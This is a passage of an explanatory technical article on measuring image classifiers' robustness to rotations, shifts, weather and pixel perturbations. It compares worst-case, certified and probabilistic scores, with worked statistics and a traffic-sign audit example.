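The same network looks much weaker under a stricter check. Shifman and Weiss also used each network's internal description of a picture to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the match in about 38% of cases. A developer who uses DINOv2 inside another system may care more about this figure than about whether the label changes.

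*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, on a grid of 169 shifts. In the worst case, two ordinary transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy in relative terms, while versions redesigned to handle shifts lost 2% and less than 1%. Other networks in the test, designed to resist shifts by whole pixels, kept their accuracy on a grid of whole-pixel shifts but lost some on a grid of half-pixel shifts, so a tester who used only whole-pixel shifts would have missed this weakness.

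A search can also be weak because the program processes pictures in batches. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) describes a test that tries several shifts and keeps the one that is worst for a whole batch of 64 pictures. A shift that is bad for one picture may be harmless for the other 63, so the score is higher than if the program picked the worst shift for each picture. The researchers point this out and add a test with one picture per batch.

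None of these tests repeats the 2019 grid of rotations and shifts, so they don't show how DINOv2 would score on it. Rotation probably remains a problem for at least some newer networks. *Tilt your Head* (2024) reports that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet often changed its label as objects turned, although that test allowed arbitrary rotations, a much larger set than the 2019 grid.

### How a certificate covers the gaps

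A certificate can cover the settings between tested ones by proving a bound on how much the classifier's scores change there. Suppose that at a rotation of 10 degrees, the correct label leads the runner-up by 6 points, and a proof shows that this lead can't change by more than 4 points per degree. The lead can't reach zero in less than 1.5 degrees, so the classifier is correct at every angle between 8.5 and 11.5 degrees. Enough overlapping intervals of this kind can cover the whole family of rotations.

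Proving such a limit for a neural network is hard. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use a tool called Super-DeepG, which starts by bounding the brightness of each pixel. As the picture turns, a pixel's brightness follows an irregular curve. The tool samples this curve at a few angles and draws one straight line just below the samples and another just above them. It then calculates how far the curve could go past the lines between samples, and moves the lines apart by that amount so that the brightness is certain to stay between them.

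A second program follows these limits through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label's lowest score is still above the highest score of every other label, the classifier is correct for every rotation in the interval. But the limits also include many pictures that no rotation can produce, and one of those can make the proof fail even when the classifier labels every real rotation correctly.

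Interval size therefore makes a large difference. For one MNIST network and rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 test images with intervals of 6 degrees and 98 with intervals of 1 degree. The network labelled 98 of the unchanged images correctly, so its true R on this sample is 100%. With 6-degree intervals, the tester could have concluded only that R was at least 88%.

A low certified score may come from a weak proof method rather than a weak classifier. For a CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the rival method FGV certified at most 23 of 100 images, however finely the tester divided the range of angles. Super-DeepG certified 65 of the 74 images that the network labelled correctly.

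Cohen and colleagues also made the proofs much faster. For the CIFAR-10 network, the older method DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds to certify the same share of images, or 1.9 seconds with fewer samples. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network that had no special training for geometric changes. The researchers, who work at the aircraft maker Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to extend the method to runway detection during landing.

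Adding parameters multiplies the computation this kind of proof needs, just as it does for a grid. For shifts of up to one pixel in both directions, the tool divided each direction into ten intervals, which gives 100 combinations to certify. Six parameters divided the same way would give a million. The researchers say their mathematics covers combined transformations, but they report no results for them.

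### Smoothing and combined transformations

Certificates for combinations on full-size photographs already existed in 2021 for a different kind of classifier. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) starts by building a "smoothed" classifier, which applies many random transformations to a picture, runs an ordinary network on each result and returns the most likely label. This resembles the majority vote in the 2019 rotation study but adds a proof.

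Brightness is the simplest example. Suppose the smoothed classifier adds the same random amount, between −100 and 100, to every pixel, with all amounts equally likely, and the ordinary network is right for 90% of these amounts. If the picture arrives 30 levels brighter, the added amounts run from −70 to 130, which shares 170 of its 200 levels with the old range. In the worst case, the network was right on all 30 levels that dropped out and is wrong on all 30 new ones. Its share of correct answers then falls from 90% to 75%, which is still a majority, so the smoothed classifier's label can't change.

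The argument works because two brightness changes in a row equal a single change. This is true only if pixel values can go outside the usual range of 0 to 255, which Li and colleagues allow. Their certificate therefore covers a slightly different set of changes from those in a test that cuts off extreme values. Rotations are harder because each one blends neighboring pixels, so two in a row don't exactly equal one. For rotations, Li and colleagues certify many closely spaced angles and prove a limit on how much the image can change between them.

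They tested 500 pictures from each data set and also searched for failures with random draws and two stronger attacks. The table gives their certified score for ImageNet and the lowest score from any of these searches, both as shares of all 500 pictures:

| Transformation family | Certified | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
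| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | 32.8% | 47.4% |

The true score lies between the values in the two columns. For brightness, they are so close that the true score is almost certain. For the combination of four transformations, they differ by 14.6 points, and we can't tell from the table whether the proof or the search accounts for most of that gap.

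These proofs have a chance of error, set at 0.1%, because the program estimates the vote from a limited number of random transformations. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for their own purpose because they need guarantees with no chance of error. Certifying one ImageNet picture took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

The certificates also apply only to the smoothed classifier, not to the ordinary network inside it when that network runs alone. Smoothing doesn't always make a classifier better. The researchers' standard ImageNet network, without smoothing, scored 37.0% under the rotation attacks and 49.8% under the scaling attacks, and the scaling score was clearly better than the smoothed classifier's. Smoothing did help against combined attacks, where the standard network fell to 4.0% under blur, shift, brightness and contrast together.

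*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations, with slightly lower certified accuracy for rotation and scaling. In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues considered broad guarantees infeasible for pictures that differ significantly from the training data. The certificates described here don't change that, because each covers only one known picture and one stated family. Neither TSS nor Super-DeepG reports results for adaptive brightness or stickers, two of the most damaging families in the traffic-sign tests.

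### When the score stops falling

Testers often plot the measured score against the complexity of the property. If the curve levels off, further complexity may do no more harm, or the search may have become too weak to find failures in the larger families.

Take 100 invented images that a classifier labels correctly when unchanged. Ten of them fail whenever the first parameter lies in a particular tenth of its range. Ten others fail only when the first two parameters both lie in particular tenths, ten more need three parameters, and so on up to six. The true R falls by 10 points with every added parameter, but the score from a fixed number of random draws does not:

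| Parameters | True R | Expected score, 1,000 draws | Expected score, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 60% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 72.6% | 62.7% |
| 6 | 40% | 72.6% | 62.6% |

With 1,000 draws, the curve is almost flat from three parameters onwards, and at six it overstates R by more than 32 points. With ten times as many draws, the score at six parameters drops by 10 points, which reveals the overestimate. An unchanged score would have been some evidence that the curve was really flat, but not proof, because both searches could still have missed rarer failures.

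A certified score can limit how many failures a search might have missed. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues' search score fell only from 37.8% for rotation to 36.4% for rotation combined with brightness and small pixel changes, so the curve looks nearly flat. The certified score for the combined changes was 26.6%. Even if the same network produced both scores, the true loss could be anything from zero to 11.2 points.

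## Turning a worst-case score into a claim about ordinary conditions

If a tester has checked every transformation in a family, they know the true R, which is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy in any conditions the family covers. How far accuracy exceeds R depends on how often the classifier gets the non-robust images wrong, which R doesn't measure.

### Why R can't exceed A

Each of the *n* images can have its own probability distribution, *D*ᵢ, over the family. No change in the family causes an error on a robust image, so its failing share *s*ᵢ is zero whatever *D*ᵢ is. A is the mean of 1 − *s*ᵢ over all *n* images. Each of the R × *n* robust images adds 1 to the sum, and every other image adds at least 0, so A ≥ R.

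The bound holds for any distributions, and they can differ from sign to sign. A sign under trees may be in shade most of the day, while a sign on a bridge is mostly in full sun. The bound also holds when the changes aren't independent. If a storm darkens every sign in a city at once, and the darkening lies within the family, the classifier still reads at least a share R of the signs correctly during the storm, which an average accuracy of R over the year would not guarantee.

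If the distribution of changes may differ from image to image, the tester can't guarantee that A is higher than R, because each non-robust image might always meet a change that makes it fail, and A would then equal R. If all images share one distribution, the tester can often guarantee more. In the invented table of four road signs and five rotations, R is 25%, but the classifier reads at least three of the four signs correctly at every angle. Under any shared distribution, A is a weighted average of the accuracies at the five angles, so it is at least 75%. However, a shared distribution is a strong assumption on a road, where a sign's surroundings affect its lighting and angle.

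Multiplying R by the clean accuracy, *c*, extends the bound to all test images. If B is the accuracy under changes on the images that the classifier misread to begin with, then

accuracy over all images = *c*A + (1 − *c*)B ≥ *c*R

The pre-trained traffic-sign network has a clean accuracy of 99.0%. Berghoff and colleagues use a made-up R of 86.5% as an example. With that R, the network's accuracy under the tested changes would be at least 0.99 × 0.865, or 85.6%.

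The bound treats B as zero, but a change can also correct an error, for example by turning a crooked sign upright. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), one network read 80.69% of unchanged house numbers correctly and 85.55% of randomly altered ones. For the traffic-sign network, such corrections could add at most one percentage point.

### How far A can lie above R

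Only non-robust images contribute errors to A. They make up a share 1 − R of the images, and if *s* now stands for their mean failing share, then

A = 1 − (1 − R)*s*

A − R = (1 − R)(1 − *s*)

| R | Mean failing share of non-robust images | A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 99% | 49 points |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 10 points |
| 95% | 2% | 99.9% | 4.9 points |
| 95% | 80% | 96% | 1 point |

The classifiers in the first two rows have the same R, but one makes an error on 1% of changed pictures and the other on 40%. Ordinary performance can therefore be good or poor when the worst-case score is low, so a low score alone is no evidence that it is poor. The tester needs *s* to find out, and most worst-case searches don't measure it because they can stop at the first failure. A high R is informative by itself, because if R is 95%, A must be between 95% and 100%.

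We can calculate *s* from the two scores by rearranging the first formula to *s* = (1 − A) / (1 − R). In Engstrom and colleagues' rotation and shift tests, classifiers got the non-robust handwritten digits wrong under roughly 7% of random changes and the non-robust CIFAR-10 photographs wrong under roughly 35%, assuming that images misclassified before any change stay misclassified.

Small pixel changes can produce an even wider gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 networks. Its ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network scored 0% under strong attacks. Under random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network kept the correct label 97.6% of the time. If the attacks had the same limit, every image had some change that caused an error, but on average only 2.4% of the possible changes did. With a limit of 0.12, accuracy under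 random changes fell to 47.1%. R would be zero at both limits, despite this difference in accuracy.

### The worst of several draws

The expected score from a search with *k* random draws per image, which is the mean of (1 − *s*ᵢ)ᵏ, is also useful as a measure in its own right. This worst-of-*k* accuracy, W(*k*), equals A when *k* is 1. As *k* grows, it falls towards the share of images whose failing share is zero, which is R if every change in the family has some chance of being drawn. Here it is for the two classifiers with an R of 50%, assuming that all non-robust images have the same failing share:

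| *k* | Failing share 2% | Failing share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 50.9% | 50.0% |

In ordinary use, *k* can be the number of times a classifier sees the same object. If a commuter's car passes the same signs on 200 working days and each trip brings an independent change, W(200) is the share of signs that the car reads correctly on every trip. The first classifier is right 99% of the time, yet it misreads 49% of the signs at least once.

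### Tolerating a small failing share

Robey and colleagues count an image as probabilistically robust if its failing share is no higher than a chosen tolerance, ρ (rho). With ρ at 5%, all images pass for the first classifier in the table above but only half pass for the second, so the score separates two classifiers with the same R. With ρ at 1%, both score 50%, because a failing share of 2% is then too high. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore report it at several tolerances.

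Some researchers use the term "probabilistic robustness" for a different quantity. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), an overview of the field, defines it for a single image as 1 − *s*ᵢ, the probability that a random change leaves the image's label unchanged. A is the average of this probability over correctly labelled images.

If a share P of the images has a failing share of at most ρ, each of them contributes at least 1 − ρ to the average, and so

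A ≥ (1 − ρ)P

In Zhang and colleagues' test, 89.8% of the ordinary network's correctly labelled images had an estimated failing share of at most 1% under the smaller noise. This guarantees an A of at least about 88.9%, whereas R gives no guarantee. However, the new bound holds only for the distribution used in the test.

#### Training for most changes instead of all

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Ordinary training reduces the loss on unchanged pictures, and adversarial training reduces it under the most harmful change a search can find. Robey and colleagues instead draw several random changes for each picture and reduce the average loss over the worst share ρ of them. This average is called conditional value at risk, and investors use it to judge how badly a portfolio may do in its worst cases.

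Suppose ρ is 10% and the program draws 20 changes. Eighteen give a loss of 0.1, and the other two give losses of 1 and 3. The ordinary average is 0.29 and the maximum is 3. The network learns to reduce the average of the worst two losses, which is 2. If the program ignored the worst 10% of draws instead, the network would learn only from the losses of 0.1.

To find the worst draws, the program keeps a loss cut-off for each picture. It raises the cut-off if more than a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it and lowers it if fewer do. Unlike a gradient search for the worst rotation, this adjustment can't get stuck at a local optimum.

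#### What the theorems cover

Robey and colleagues' first theorem shows how much a tiny tolerance can matter. It considers two classes of points that form round clouds in *d* dimensions, with each point moved by a random step of limited length. For the best linear classifier, the difference between the error rate with any fixed tolerance above zero and the ordinary error rate shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√*d* as *d* grows. With zero tolerance, a difference remains however large *d* becomes.

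For example, suppose two equally common classes form clouds in 3,072 dimensions, as in a 32-by-32 colour picture. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 and its centre is 3 units from the decision boundary. Steps of up to 2 units are allowed. The classifier mislabels 0.13% of unchanged points. For 15.9% of points, at least one allowed step leads to a wrong label. But for only about 0.18% of points do more than 1% of the allowed steps lead to a wrong label, because nearly all random steps run almost parallel to the boundary, and 99% move the point less than 0.084 units towards it.

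The theorem explains why R and A can differ so much when every pixel varies independently. It doesn't extend to natural changes such as a uniform change in brightness, which can move an image directly toward the boundary.

A second theorem concerns the number of training examples needed. The researchers construct a set of classifiers for which learning to withstand every change takes more and more examples as a chosen minimum tolerance shrinks. If the tolerance is at least that minimum, a fixed number of examples is enough. They built the set for the proof, so the result doesn't predict how many photographs a traffic-sign network needs.

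#### What the experiments found

Robey and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, as shares of all test images, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value:

| Training | Unchanged | Random changes | Attack | Failing share at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
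| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| Worst share of random draws | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The new method has the lowest score under attack but the highest score with a 1% tolerance. With that tolerance, it leads DALE, the next best method, by 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" in the paper's text. Its lead is much smaller on the other two data sets, at 1.8 points for house numbers and 0.2 for digits.

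Zhang and colleagues later reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team counts. Zhang and colleagues score only the images that a network labels correctly when unchanged, while Robey and colleagues score all of them. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores by the clean accuracy puts them on the second basis:

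| Training | Unchanged | Failing share at most 1%, correct images only | The same, all images | Random changes up to 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| Worst share of random draws | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 79.5% |

(The products ignore any misread images that a change happens to correct.)

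Adversarial training has the best score in the third column and the worst in the fourth. Its answers are very stable, but its clean accuracy is 11 points lower than that of ordinary training. Under the larger noise, the stability outweighs the lost accuracy. The best network for a user therefore depends on how strongly images are changed in ordinary use, and R doesn't contain that information.

Robey and colleagues' published definition compares every answer with the correct label, so an image that stays misread counts as a failure. This addresses Zhang and colleagues' concern that including misread images in Robey's program may be inconsistent, because a network that stays wrong isn't robust in any useful sense. A more serious problem is that the 2022 training method did worse than plain training on random noise in the later comparison, under either way of counting. The measure is useful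 whether or not that method is the best way to improve a network's score on it.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes the 2022 study as one chapter, then turns to natural variation and to images from sources absent in training. Another chapter applies the idea of a quantile to whole sources of data, with the aim that a network do well on most new sources rather than on average or in the worst case. Others have since applied the measure to medical images in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), and work on training continues in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

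### Estimating the failing share of one image

If a classifier gets 299 random changes of one stop sign right, the tester can be 95% confident that the sign's failing share is below 1%. A general formula for other limits and confidence levels appears in a late-1990s study of control systems by Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. To support a failing share of at most ε with a confidence of 1 − δ, the number of failure-free draws must be at least

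*N* = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

| Failing share at most | Confidence | Draws without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4,603 |

If some draws do fail, the limit is higher. Three failures in 299 draws, for example, support a failing share below about 2.6%.

The 95% confidence applies to one image at a time. If each of 12,500 images failed on exactly 1% of possible draws, about 620 would still pass all 299 draws. To be 95% confident about every image that passes, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 12,500, which raises the number of draws to 1,237 per image. At 170 pictures per second, the whole set then takes about 25 hours instead of six.

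Too few draws can distort a published score. Robey and colleagues drew 100 changes per image to measure random-change accuracy. If they also used only 100 draws for the 1% tolerance, an image would pass with at most one failure, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% would have a 40% chance of passing. Images that wrongly fail would offset some of this error.

Estimating A for the whole test set takes less computation. Bai and colleagues quote a standard bound showing that 18,445 draws, each pairing a random image with a random change, are enough to estimate A to within one point with 95% confidence. That many draws would take less than two minutes at the same speed.

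Very rare failures take a great many random draws to measure, and Zhao lists several methods that need fewer. One of them, multi-level splitting, approaches the failures in stages. For example, the correct label's lead might drop below 5 points in 10% of the first draws. The program then generates new changes from that 10%, and the lead might drop below 3 points in 10% of the new ones. If six such stages lead to a wrong label, the estimated failing share is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after thousands of runs instead of millions. The estimate can still miss a failure that lies far from all the changes that leave the correct label with a small lead. Of the 15 papers in Zhao's table of methods, most deal with pixel noise and only two deal with changes such as rotations.

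A system that fails at almost none of its possible settings may still not be robust. Bai and colleagues drew 4,603 settings for a control system with four uncertain parameters and found it stable at every one. They concluded with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of settings are worse than the worst one drawn. Yet their equations show that the system isn't stable when the first parameter is exactly 0.01. These settings form an infinitely thin slice of the range, so random draws will practically never hit them. The system therefore fails the worst-case test, even though the share of settings at which it fails may be zero.

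### The choice of distribution

A failing share depends on both the image and the distribution. Bai and colleagues point out that the same system can have a failing share of zero if the distribution avoids all failing settings, or 100% if it contains only failing settings. The stop sign in the table of rotations has a failing share of 20% with equal odds and 5% with the more realistic ones. The distribution also matters for real networks. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network kept 47.1% of its correct labels under uniform noise with a limit of 0.12, but only 30.6% under Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.12.

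Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, recommend building a separate distribution of perturbations for each application, and if necessary for each input, from knowledge of the application's sensors and errors. They then estimate how often the label changes, using 10,000 draws per input in their first examples. Assuming that errors in different measurements were correlated changed the estimates noticeably for iris flower measurements but made little difference for a set of radar data. They also applied the method to fog forecasts for Graz airport, where they had reliable information on the uncertainty of the weather data.

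They warn that random draws are bound to fail for inputs with many dimensions. More dimensions do make it harder to explore every region where failures may lie and to describe the real distribution. But when the distribution is known, 299 draws are as good for measuring the failing share with 3,072 pixel values as with one angle, because the formula for *N* doesn't contain the number of dimensions.

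A tester who doesn't know the real distribution may choose a uniform one, in which every setting is equally likely. Bai and colleagues give two arguments for this. First, the failing share then equals the fraction of the family's volume that fails. Second, if the system's behaviour changes only gradually from one setting to the next, uniform draws need the fewest tries to come close to the worst setting, because any other distribution covers some region more thinly and the worst setting may lie there.

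Uniform draws can also be cautious. They overstate the failing share if only large changes cause errors and most real changes are small, as with the stop sign. Barmish and Lagoa, whom Bai and colleagues cite, proved a result of this kind, but it requires the harmless settings to form a symmetric region without gaps or dents. Bai and colleagues note that this condition generally doesn't hold. It fails in the invented brightness example, where the classifier gets two signs wrong only when they are 20 levels darker. Giving the four listed brightness levels equal odds gives a failing share of 25%, but the failing share in use is 60%.

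The meaning of "uniform" also depends on how the tester measures a change. Suppose the contrast can vary between half and twice the original, and a classifier misclassifies an image whenever the contrast is lower than in the original. If the tester draws factors uniformly from 0.5 to 2, the classifier fails on 33% of draws. If the tester draws uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally large steps, it fails on 50%.

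A uniform test is more useful if we can limit how far its distribution is from the one in use. If no change is more than *m* times as likely in use as in the test, the failing share in use is at most *m* times the measured share. For example, if the measured share is 1% and *m* is 5, at most 5% fail in use. In the brightness example, *m* is 2.4 and the measured share is 25%, so the limit is 60%, which is exactly the share that fails in use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) also looks for a conservative estimate when the distribution is unknown. A tester who assumes nothing about the distribution can use only R.

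### Pessimistic scores and repeatable failures

The arithmetic supports the view that worst-case scores are too pessimistic for use without attackers, because nobody in ordinary use chooses the one harmful pattern out of billions. Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in such settings and that keeping the risk below an acceptable limit is enough. Robey and colleagues add that training against the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures to protect against rare events.

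Scher and Trügler also object to a related worst-case measure, the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label, because it doesn't determine how often random changes cause errors. One input may be close to the decision boundary in a few directions and far from it in all others. Another may be somewhat further away but have the boundary curving around it on several sides. Random changes can cause errors equally often for both, although the first has the shorter distance. In their tests on the flower and radar data, this distance and the error rate under random changes ranked some of the inputs in a different order.

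The opposing argument starts from whether an error repeats in later frames. A failing share of 1% might come from sensor noise that changes with every frame, or from low sun that shines on a sign on a few mornings each year. In both cases, *s* is 1%, and so is the sign's contribution to A. Noise will spoil an occasional frame, and a vote over 30 frames will almost certainly correct the error. Low sun will spoil all 30 frames, for every car with the same network that passes at that time.

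This matters most when a safety design relies on several channels. Three channels that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together once in a million cases if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred if low sun causes the failures and affects all three at once. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) covers this problem in obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. Their design requires three channels to agree and otherwise switches to a safe state. They calculate less than one hazard in ten million hours for trains of up to 120 km/h, provided that the channels fail independently.

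Peleska and colleagues estimate the remaining probability of systematic, safety-critical errors. They divide the possible pictures into classes according to how the network processes them, so that the tests cover each class. A single average over all pictures could be excellent even if the network failed on every picture in one small class. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues more generally that an average over test cases is easy to compute but need not be the probability of any well-defined event, and that robustness may not be only a matter of rates.

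The objection to averages is strongest when failures share a cause, but it doesn't make R a better estimate of ordinary accuracy. Like an average, R counts the sign with the sun problem and the sign with the noise problem in the same way. Telling them apart requires looking at the failures. Berghoff and colleagues did this for their self-trained network and found that it was less robust in direct sunlight and at very low brightness. They suggest plotting robustness over the whole range of settings instead of giving one total, and adding pictures of the weak conditions to the training data.

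## Checking that the claim fits the conditions of use, and reporting it

R is a lower bound on accuracy only for conditions inside the transformation family and images like those in the test. Real use rarely matches the test in both respects, so the tester has to work out to what extent the bound still holds.

### Conditions outside the family

Suppose a family covers rotation, brightness and blur, and a complete search gives an R of 95%. The car meets 10% of its signs in rain or fog, which the family doesn't contain. An error can then occur only if the image isn't robust, which is true of 5% of images, or if the sign is in rain or fog. Even if these cases never overlap, they add up to 15%, so accuracy is at least 85%. In general, if a share *q* of encounters lies outside the family, then

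accuracy in use ≥ R − *q*

This guarantee holds even if some signs are in fog far more often than others. It is useful only when someone has measured *q* and found it to be small. If half of all encounters lie outside the family, an R of 95% guarantees only 45%.

A manufacturer can also reduce *q* by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. According to the BSI, the most automated cars in standard use in Germany in early 2022 could drive themselves on motorways at low speed and in good weather, with a person ready to take over. A classifier in such a car doesn't need to read signs in a snowstorm, as long as the car detects the snow. A fully automated car has to work in all conditions, so its maker can't reduce *q* this way.

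Some systems try to detect bad pictures and discard them. Atif and colleagues tested such detectors on traffic signs with simulated camera failures. The detectors caught a large share of the pictures that the classifier would have misread, but they also discarded some that it would have read correctly. A system that discards every rainy picture makes no errors in rain because it reads no signs there, so a tester should report the share of discarded pictures next to the accuracy.

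For simulated weather, *q* is strictly close to 100%, because a photograph taken in real rain will never match a rain program's output pixel for pixel. The bound then applies to the simulation, and only measurements can establish how well the simulation represents real road conditions.

### Different images, or too few

R describes only the pictures in the test set, and a similar set can give a very different score. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. The tree has a robustness of 0.7 on one set of points and 0.4 on another set close by, because more points in the second set lie near its decision boundaries. The paper proposes a stricter measure, resilience. A test point is resilient if it is robust and no allowed change alters the label of any point in a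 small neighbourhood around it. In the example, resilience is 0.4 on both sets. The paper's method for checking resilience was developed for decision trees, and ordinary robustness proofs can't be used directly because they cover one input at a time.

Chance also matters. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent images, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An R of 86.5% is accurate to about 0.6 points with 12,500 images and to about 4.7 points with 200. Sets of real bad-weather images often have fewer than 200. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a set of real fog images, Foggy Driving, that has 101. A system that classified 90% of them correctly could have a true accuracy from about 84% to 96%.

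Repeating a test on the same few pictures doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few. *SignRAG* (2025) describes a system that identifies road signs by looking them up in a database. On 181 real signs filmed from a vehicle, the system averaged 82.5% over five runs, about 13 points below its result in an ideal setting. The runs ranged from 80.6% to 84.3%, but all five used the same signs, so this range measures only how much the program varies from run to run. The uncertainty from having only 181 signs is larger, about 5.5 points either way.

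### Families that change the correct label

A family of image changes can also be too wide. If it contains changes that alter the correct label, the worst-case score R falls for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality. R is still a lower bound on accuracy in ordinary use as long as the family contains the ordinary conditions, but it gives very little information about that accuracy.

For example, suppose the family lets a sticker cover the first digit of a speed limit. A classifier that reads the digits will fail on every such sign, so its R is zero. That score guarantees nothing about its accuracy on the road, where it may read 99.9% of these signs correctly. A classifier could score higher only by relying on something other than the digit, such as the scenery behind the sign, and this would make it worse in use.

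Showing the failing pictures to people reveals this problem but doesn't fix the score. Suppose 80 of 100 images fail a complete search, and people can't read the failing picture for 50 of them. Moving all 50 to the robust group and reporting 70% would be wrong, because some may also fail under a milder change that leaves the sign readable. The R for readable changes is between 20% and 70%. To find it, the tester has to narrow the family to readable changes and search again.

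### The BSI audit of a traffic-sign assistant

Alagarswamy and colleagues drew up 50 audit requirements for AI in vehicles and tried some of them on a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs but doesn't control the car. They trained its classifier, a common network called ResNet-18, on the German dataset GTSRB without data augmentation. One requirement was that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. They interpreted this as accuracy above 90% in heavy rain, and also tried a version that replaced the rain with a gradient-based pixel attack. The 90% and the rain were only examples, and they left the actual choices to experts on each application.

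The exact counts appear in a conference talk by the BSI's von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*. Clean accuracy was above 99%.

| Test | Correct, of 2,580 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heavy rain | 2,031 | 78.7% | 77.1% to 80.3% |
| Pixel attack | 552 | 21.4% | 19.8% to 23.0% |

The assistant failed both versions. The rain result is clear, although its interval is probably too narrow. GTSRB comes from video, and Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 frames of each physical sign, so the 2,580 pictures may show as few as 86 signs. If the classifier always got either all 30 frames of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the interval would be 8.7 points either way. Its upper end would be 87.4%, still below 90%.

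A narrow pass would have been much less certain. Even with 2,580 independent pictures, a score of 90.5% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 1.1 points, so the true accuracy could be below 90%.

The auditors probably used 60 pictures from each of GTSRB's 43 classes, since that gives the total of 2,580 and they used 60 per class in another part of the audit. Rare signs would then count as much as common ones, which is sensible for finding weak classes but doesn't match how often each sign appears on a road. If the classifier read half the classes with 90% accuracy and the others with 67.4%, the equal-weight average would be 78.7%. On a road where the easier classes made up 90% of the signs, accuracy would be 87.7%.

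The rain test seems to have measured the average case, although the requirement mentions a worst case. There is one result per picture, so the program apparently drew one rain pattern for each picture and didn't search for the most harmful one. The 78.7% therefore estimates accuracy in this simulated rain, and R for the same rain would be lower.

#### Why the attack figure is no bound on the rain figure

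The attack result isn't a safe lower limit for rain, even though it is 57 points lower than the rain result, because the attack's family doesn't contain rain. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.3. If that refers to the usual scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 76 of the 255 brightness levels. A pale streak of rain at a brightness of 200 in front of a dark background at 60 changes the pixel by 140 levels, more than the attack allows. Another classifier could do well under the attack and badly in rain, for instance if its developers had trained it only against small pixel changes.

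A gradient search may miss failures, so the 21.4% isn't even a lower bound for pixel changes within the budget. The family of allowed changes is probably too wide as well. If a sign has letters at 200 and a background at 60, the attack is allowed to darken the letters by 70 and brighten the background by 70, which leaves a uniform grey picture at 130 that nobody can read.

A person at the roadside can't change individual pixel values in a car's camera. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that attacks on the physical environment pose a larger threat and matter more for testing.

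### Do simulated changes predict real ones?

The auditors simulated the rain with a standard image-processing program and noted that experts would need to judge whether its strength and the shape of its drops were realistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes two ways to check such a simulation. A direct check compares the physical or statistical properties of simulated and real conditions, such as the size and density of the drops. An indirect check compares the classifier's results under those conditions, for example by filming signs in a real downpour and checking whether accuracy is again close to 79%.

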